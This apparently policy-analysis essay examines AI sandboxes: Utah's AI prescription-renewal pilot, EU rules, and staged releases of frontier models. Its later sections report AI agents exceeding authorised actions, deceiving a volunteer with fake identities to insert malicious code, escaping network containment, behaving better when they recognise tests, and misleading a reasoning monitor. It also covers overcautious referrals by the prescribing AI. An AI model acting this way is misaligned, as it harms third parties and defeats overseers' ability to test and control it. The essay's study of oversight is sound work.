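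The contract states that the waiver is not an endorsement and requires Doctronic to get permission before mentioning the waiver in advertising. The state was less careful in its launch announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which presented Utah as the first state to "safely evaluate" autonomous AI for renewals. The state had no results yet, which makes this a clear example of Allen's "cheerleader" problem.

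### Three phases and no pass mark

For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah must review each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which draws on interviews with the company's founders, describes the plan differently. It reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. An April 2026 letter from state officials is closer to the contract and requires that, in the second phase, a clinician review each prescription soon after it is issued. The difference matters because the second phase is meant to be the only one in which the AI acts alone while doctors still review every case.

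The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score the AI must reach before doctors can check less. State officials have written that the AI must first show "consistent safety", and they may well apply that strictly. But a regulator that sets the standard after seeing the results can always choose one that the results meet, and outsiders can't tell whether it lowered the standard.

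The last phase would be slow to reveal a rare fault. If doctors read 10% of renewals, a particular kind of bad renewal will have reached ten patients on average by the time one appears in the sample, or twenty if they read 5%. A patient or pharmacist would probably report a missed allergy sooner. If a drug is slowly damaging someone's kidneys, the sample may be the main protection, but only if the reviewer can see the kidney results.

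### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published figures for the pilot's first five months, when doctors were still approving every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to doctors, who judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

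| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second would have renewed | 43 |
| Neither doctor would have renewed on the AI's information | 22 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The state did not publish the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample only as small. The contract's first phase covers 250 patients, which sets a rough ceiling. If each patient made one request, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, including about 5 that neither doctor backed. With so few cases, the true share of recommended renewals that neither doctor would back could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The actual sample may have been smaller, although some patients came back to renew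 a second or third drug.

The 5 were not necessarily dangerous, since a lab result that a doctor asks for may turn out to be normal. But even if doctors had found no dangerous recommendations among the 180, the AI could still, by the rule for harm-free trials, be making one in every 60. If doctors also read every decision for the next 1,000 patients and found nothing dangerous, that upper limit would fall to about 1 in 300. If they read only a tenth of those decisions, it would fall to about 1 in 84. A service that handled 100,000 renewals a year and made a dangerous error in 1 of every 300 would put more than 300 patients at risk each year.

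### Why 97% flatters the system

The procedure behind the 97% figure could raise the AI's score but never lower it, because a second doctor looked at a case only when the first had doubts about the AI's recommendation. If a second doctor had read every recommended renewal and been as demanding as the first, that doctor would also have objected to 9%. The two agreed in objecting to 3%, so the second would have objected to another 6% that the first had approved, and both doctors would have approved only about 85%.

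That estimate implies that two doctors reach the same verdict about 88% of the time, so the AI's 91% agreement rate with doctors is about as good as doctors' agreement with one another. The state reached the same conclusion in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board. Still, 91% is the fairer headline figure. It is also lower than the figure Doctronic cited before the pilot, from a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care is a different task, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a regulator should expect results to worsen when a system moves to a new task.

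The doctors were also Doctronic's own, and the company wants the pilot to succeed. I worry less about dishonesty than about habit, because a doctor who has approved 50 sensible renewals in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The state has since started an independent review, which could deal with this if the outside doctors judge cases without knowing what the AI or the first doctor decided.

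Even a fully independent reviewer would miss some errors, because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned that a patient had developed kidney disease, the doctor probably wouldn't know either, and the two would agree on the wrong answer. Agreement rates are therefore a much better test of the AI's reasoning than of whether it asked the right questions. To test the questions, reviewers would have to compare a sample of cases with the patients' full medical records, or call the patients.

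After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Because the AI and doctors were working together, this record can't show how the AI would perform alone. Where they disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thinks the system's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits stop it from dispensing controlled drugs. The state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

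The overcautious referrals, a different kind of error, create pressure to loosen the system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune" it to approve more. If it had approved every case that doctors thought it had wrongly referred, its approval rate would have risen from 72% to about 81%. The state wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. But once Doctronic adjusts the system, the earlier results will no longer describe the version in use. The contract has no rule for when a change is large enough to send the pilot back to full review.

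### The medical board's call to stop

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the recommendation. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued mainly that a renewal is a medical decision, because the doctor is also supposed to check the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who miss that check, it warned, may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

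The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its strongest argument was that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were getting the ordinary standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the office had adopted many of their suggestions, and that the board's role was advisory. The state's answer covered only the first phase, whereas the board's fears were about the later ones, when the AI acts alone. But suspending a phase in which doctors check everything would have removed the safest chance to learn whether those fears were justified.

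Leaving out the state medical board was an avoidable mistake. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, had promised to share results with the board. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board and asked for its help judging the data and about 40 new proposals.

The American College of Physicians also opposed any plan to let AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time of approval, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that renewals often require individual judgement. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thought the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the AI injures someone. She also warned that once a system is accepted, the seller can change it a great deal without facing the same scrutiny again. The state's slides list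 her as a member of its new advisory group on AI in healthcare, which is at least some sign that the state listens to critics.

The state's case for continuing the pilot is that some patients now go without their medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. It also cites a figure that 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, says that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for roughly 30% of the failure to take medicines as prescribed. If so, quick renewals could prevent a lot of harm, but the pilot would have to measure how many of its patients would otherwise have run out of medicine, since some would have phoned their doctor instead.

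### What changed, and who prompted it

The same memo proposed specific changes, which makes this one of the few sandboxes with a dated "before" and "after". The biggest dispute was over whether the AI should see a patient's full medical record, including lab results and doctors' notes. Critics wanted this because pharmacy records show only which drugs the patient collected. The memo acknowledged that full records matter most for long-term illness, but noted that many renewals already happen without them, for instance when a covering doctor works through a queue of requests or a pharmacist gives an emergency 30-day supply.

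The office considered requiring either the full record or a free video visit with a doctor. It rejected the requirement because that would shut out patients with no regular doctor, who may have the most to gain. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the visit, and record the reason when they refuse. This protects access, but the AI's questions will be the only safeguard for the patients with the least information on file.

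The memo's other proposals went further:

- Doctronic would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.
- Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also need current lab results and regular visits.
- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids by itself, and long-term users would have to see a doctor.
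- Patients on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.
- Doctronic would delete the clause in its terms of service under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and would no longer apply a cap on damages that could be as low as $200.

The last proposal matters a great deal because compensation is one of the main safeguards in a live test. The contract preserved patients' right to sue, but patients also had to accept company terms that tried to take most of that right away. Although a court might have ignored the clause, a patient who had read it could easily have concluded that a claim was pointless.

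The state's slides for the medical board suggest that the state adopted much of this, including clearer liability terms, better rules on medical records, new procedures for certain drugs and the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide. There are still gaps. The memo's rules for blood thinners do not name ticagrelor, a drug on the original list that also prevents clots. The memo also says the list excludes drugs that need routine lab tests, but notes elsewhere that kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

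These design changes probably make the pilot safer, but the live test does not seem to have prompted them. The memo credits the drug rules to public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, and the debate over records to the pilot's critics. Anyone with the right training could have raised the same points from the drug list and the terms of service before launch. In effect, the boards carried out an impact assessment four months late. If the state had consulted them first, it could have used the first phase to look for problems that a review on paper would miss.

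### New pilots with stricter contracts

In October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots and outside evaluators. One, by Nolla Health, lets AI issue first prescriptions, not just renewals, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It covers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, for adults with non-severe acne. The system uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions to choose from treatments that doctors approved in advance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier use. The other two pilots had not started. August AI's will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness's will design pelvic floor exercises for women.

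The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), differs from its contract with Doctronic in ways that suggest the state learned from its first attempt.

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, daily |
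| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | Weekly |
| The 12 months start | When the parties sign | When the product launches |
| Terms that limit the company's liability for harm | No ban in the original contract | Banned, and the state reads the terms before launch |
| Outside auditors | Added during the pilot | Written into the contract |

The ban on liability disclaimers is an unusually clear example of a regulator applying what it learned. The state found a specific fault in one company's terms in May and had banned it in another company's contract by October. Finding the fault didn't require any patients, though it did require a real contract to go wrong.

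Doctronic signed its 12-month contract in October 2025 but launched in January 2026, so it lost more than two months before treating anybody. After five months of operation it was still in the first phase. Even if it had reached 250 patients by then, at the same pace the next 1,000 would take 20 months, longer than the contract could last with its extension. The original term ended in late October 2026. No newer results seem to have come out, so the published evidence on AI renewing prescriptions still covers only AI with a doctor checking everything.

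Nolla's smaller patient numbers are easier to reach but provide weaker evidence of safety. If none of the 600 patients in its first two stages comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 200. That may be acceptable for a rash from an acne cream but would be far too high for serious harm from a blood thinner. It would be better to base the size of each stage on the severity of the likely harm than to pick a round number, though neither contract explains how the state chose its figures.

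Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device needing approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that federal law might allow only licensed humans to prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If the FDA changed its position, Utah's waivers wouldn't protect the companies.

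Utah will also have to decide what permanent rules will follow the waivers. Its slides suggest four possible models. An AI could work under a doctor's supervision, as some health workers do. It could be licensed after an FDA evaluation and a supervised "residency". It could have to succeed in formal clinical trials, or be monitored for as long as it is in use. Until the state decides, the waivers could continue for years, as Canada's did for crypto platforms. Forty new proposals are already a lot for a small office to supervise.

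### Europe's slower start

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2, 2026, alone or jointly with other countries. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. The delay makes sense if regulators aren't ready, since an understaffed sandbox gives firms credibility without much supervision. But it also gives developers of high-risk systems less time to try out the Act's requirements with a regulator's help.

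Utah lifts a ban and monitors the results, whereas the EU's sandboxes leave the rules in force. In an EU sandbox, the developer and the authority agree a plan, and the authority can halt the test if it finds serious risks that cannot be reduced. When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the bodies that check compliance must take into account in the developer's favour.

The Act's rules for testing high-risk systems on the public outside a sandbox are stricter than Utah's in some respects. A test can last six months and be extended once, for six more. People must normally consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A company testing hiring software could meet that last condition by having a recruiter reconsider rejected candidates. Meeting it would be much harder for prescriptions, because nobody can undo a drug a patient has already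 taken.

Spain's government set up a sandbox by decree in November 2023, before the AI Act was final, so that companies could try out the coming requirements. The sandbox received 44 applications and admitted 12 systems, of which 11 had completed the programme by June 2026. Spain has also published guides to help other companies apply the rules. The guides are an example of a regulator using what it learned from a sandbox, and they may reach far more companies than the 12 that took part.

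Spain has published no data on harm, though. Completing the programme shows that a developer worked through requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but not that its system makes fewer mistakes. A hiring tool could keep excellent records and still wrongly reject older applicants. To learn whether the sandbox made the products safer, Spain could publish each system's error rate on the same test at entry and exit, broken down by affected group. Even 11 such comparisons would be more informative about safety than the completion rate.

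The Act may eventually make some of this public. Authorities must report on their sandboxes every year, including incidents and lessons learned, and publish at least a summary. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that waits until the new deadline to open its sandbox won't have to report until August 2028.

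## Staged releases and pre-release tests of AI agents

Most of the AI agents that people use have never been through a regulator's sandbox. Their developers release them in stages, first to their own staff, then to vetted organisations and finally to everyone. The developers decide for themselves when an agent is ready for the next stage, although they also want to sell it. Several of these companies' tests went wrong in 2026, and the published accounts reveal more about what a test can miss than most reports from official sandboxes do.

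### From staff to the public

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave about 150 organisations a preview of a new model called Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later it released a public version, Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Anthropic had also introduced a 24-hour review before its own staff could use the preview more widely as an agent, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The review focused on alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

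Anthropic's release of November 9, 2026 kept the split between vetted and public users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes. Vetted access has therefore become permanent, whereas a place in a sandbox is meant to be temporary.

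A release to vetted users is only a limited test of a public release. If each of the 150 organisations had given the preview 1,000 tasks and none had gone badly, the rule for harm-free trials implies that the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 50,000. At that rate, there would be 200 bad outcomes a day if the public gave the model 10 million tasks a day. Vetted users also do different work from the public, often with a different product. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5, the vetted version from June, lacked the safety filters built into Fable 5, so its users could not find out how well those filters worked.

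OpenAI divides the development and release of its models into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, models stay in sealed environments during research. Once staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and after release it guards against large-scale misuse. Staff must review a model before each move to wider use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

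These reviews can delay a release. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Few of the sandboxes and assessments in earlier sections left such a clear record of a launch delayed over safety. But Beaumont gives no figure for the bar, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, and Utah's prescription pilot has the same gap.

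### The September pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model that was supposed to be offline gained limited internet access. The model found a gap in the network filter and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

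OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with better alignment training. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for gaps in the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). These design changes can be traced to a test, although the test exposed the weakness by accident.

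OpenAI has also begun to write something close to an impact assessment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. Ideally these would be safety cases, like those California now requires for driverless cars. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

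### What the tests before release missed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

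| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at their most capable, so the agents did not break out of a sealed environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour, but it shows that the behaviour was possible. The 44 clean runs are weak evidence about the other models, because even if all five behaved alike, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

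In the assessment it published with Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour in pre-release tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The British test took place about seven weeks after the release. By then, Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests of the kind the company runs before release. A contractor's mistake had left those tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were offline.

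In its review of the four incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried an exercise that could not be solved within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain, as they do in any impact assessment.

### Models that notice they are being tested

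Trials rely on the product behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Drugs and cars meet this condition fairly well, but AI models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Claude models could tell test scenarios from real use when asked, but could not reliably distinguish AISI's own simulated workplace from real records. Realistic tests are therefore possible, though they take work. In a separate experiment in April, an agent in one of AISI's sandboxes inferred who was operating it and identified the institute by name, despite precautions.

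After the July incident, AISI replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. They attacked less often, but their output also more often described the scenario as a test, so the improvement may come partly from better behaviour and partly from better detection of tests. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's replays, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulated runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after their output had correctly described the environment as simulated.

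Trials without harm would be much weaker evidence of safety if the agent could tell when it was being tested. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 of every 100 real tasks but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. A series of 299 trials, which would normally have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, would have only a 26% chance. The tester would need about 3,000 trials to get back to 95%, and could calculate that number only by knowing how often the agent recognises a test.

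Evidence from ordinary use can supplement tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic checked whether a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught its incidents, and found that it would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

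### Open-ended tasks

Utah could check its prescription pilot against a list of drugs because the chatbot had one task, but nobody can write a comparable list for a general agent that browses the web and runs code. The project description that every impact assessment starts from is therefore too vague to support many predictions. A sandbox that caps only the number of customers also fails to limit exposure, because an agent working for one customer can contact thousands of strangers.

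The usual remedy is to limit what the agent can do. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cybersecurity tests and will require staff to justify internet access each time. Anthropic believes isolating its tests as intended would have prevented its incidents. It also found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that its coding product's automatic checks would have blocked two. These results come from replaying known cases, so the filters may do worse on new ones.

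Caps work best where regulators can express them in money. If 5,000 people try a payment agent that can spend at most £100 a day for each of them, they can lose at most £500,000 a day, and the firm can set that sum aside. A cap on messages to strangers doesn't limit losses to a known sum in the same way. A tightly capped trial may also understate what the agent will do once the cap goes up. AISI reports that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power.

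### Updates after approval

Sandboxes and assessments usually approve one version of a product. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had followed it with Fable 5.1 and 5.2 by November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. A standard six-month FCA test that started on the day of Fable 5's release would have ended a month after the third version appeared. Anthropic also changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. Such an update can change the risk even when the model stays the same.

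Updates can make an agent safer or more dangerous, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulations, but AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted the kind of attack seen in July more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the assessment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company means to comply with new laws, requires a fresh assessment at least every six months and after updates or integrations that raise the risk. Canada requires a new form when a department significantly modifies a system. Six months is too long when a developer replaces a model every two or three, so most of the protection depends on reassessing after riskier changes. But the developer, which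 has a launch date to meet, decides whether an update raises the risk. Requiring every new version to repeat a fixed set of tests would remove that discretion, though models may learn to recognise the tests.

AISI made this kind of mistake itself. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Updating a product without updating the test conditions can make a previously safe trial dangerous.

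### Many copies with the same fault

Thousands of copies of one model share every fault, so they aren't independent trials. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of the same model attacked the same real target. In the British test, one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so runs that started separately still affected one another.

Suppose 5,000 people use an agent for six months without harm. If the main danger is a fault that strikes every copy on the same day, such as a reaction to a change on a popular website, the trial provides about 180 observations, one for each day, rather than 5,000. Its result is then compatible with every copy failing once every 60 days on average. A longer trial could rule out that failure rate, but adding users would not help.

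Stopping a faulty agent that runs as many copies requires a control that reaches all of them quickly. After the September failure, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. That is far faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only once somebody decides to act, and in September the alert and acknowledgement alone took up to 18 minutes. AISI's agents were acting outside the exercise from July 25, but its staff noticed only on July 28, and then stopped everything within an hour. In both cases, faster detection would matter at least as much as a faster switch. Another limitation is that *Control Room* covers OpenAI's research systems, while most copies of a released model work for customers.

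Lawmakers are also considering a power to shut down AI systems. According to Callahan's *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the sponsors of an American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, cite the British test as a reason for urgency. A legal duty to have a switch would be more convincing if it also required testing, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown existed in September but did not work.

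### Harm to people who never agreed

Sandboxes protect customers through consent, refunds and complaints. None of these help people who have no contract with the firm and may not know that an agent was involved. In one of Anthropic's incidents, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that Mythos 5 had published. The British institute was able to contact the people its agents had targeted only because it had records of what the agents did.

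Detailed logs are the main remedy, and Anthropic's search for incidents shows their value and limits. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. That search missed a set of records, and a second search in August found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious. Without the logs, nobody would have notified the victims of the January incident, but the company found it only seven months after it happened.

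Companies may not keep logs that long for ordinary customers. Anthropic deletes the user data it holds for safety purposes after 30 days in almost all cases, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. An incident like the one in January would probably have been impossible to reconstruct by August if it had happened in a customer's account. Keeping everything for a year would help injured third parties but reduce customers' privacy. A sensible compromise might be to keep a record of the agent's outside actions, such as which systems it contacted and when, and delete the conversations.

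To prevent harm, logs must also be read while the agent is working. AISI found its incident through general security monitoring and is now building monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents.

### Action across borders

A financial regulator can limit a test to customers in its own country, but AI agents can act in other countries over the internet. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics in June 2026, and the Australian authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. A waiver from an American regulator would not have applied in Australia, and an Australian regulator could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its computers in the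 United States.

OpenAI has called for compatible international approaches to measuring what models can do and deciding when development should slow or stop. There is little evidence that such cooperation works for trials, since the financial regulators managed to run few joint sandbox tests. Sharing warnings is a more modest aim because regulators don't have to agree on who may enter a test. A fixed deadline for telling foreign authorities about an incident might have saved Australia most of the three months.

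### What New York and California require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the very largest models. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. When they release a new model or substantially change an old one, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. The law also protects whistleblowers.

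After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which is the earliest stage of a release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

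California's law lets the developer choose its tests, set the level of risk it will accept and decide when to release, without a regulator's approval. The developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the reasons. OpenAI was revising its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That revision tightened the rules, but a company under commercial pressure could also revise its rules to loosen them.

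Developers also decide whether outsiders test a model before release. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its latest model from the British institute's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In November OpenAI let four organisations, including the testing group METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI can end the arrangement because no law in either state requires it to continue.

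California's definition of an incident that developers must report mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their own developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe. In the British test, the agent deceived a volunteer on a software project, and nobody was hurt. A developer whose agent did the same thing in a customer's account would probably not have to tell the state.
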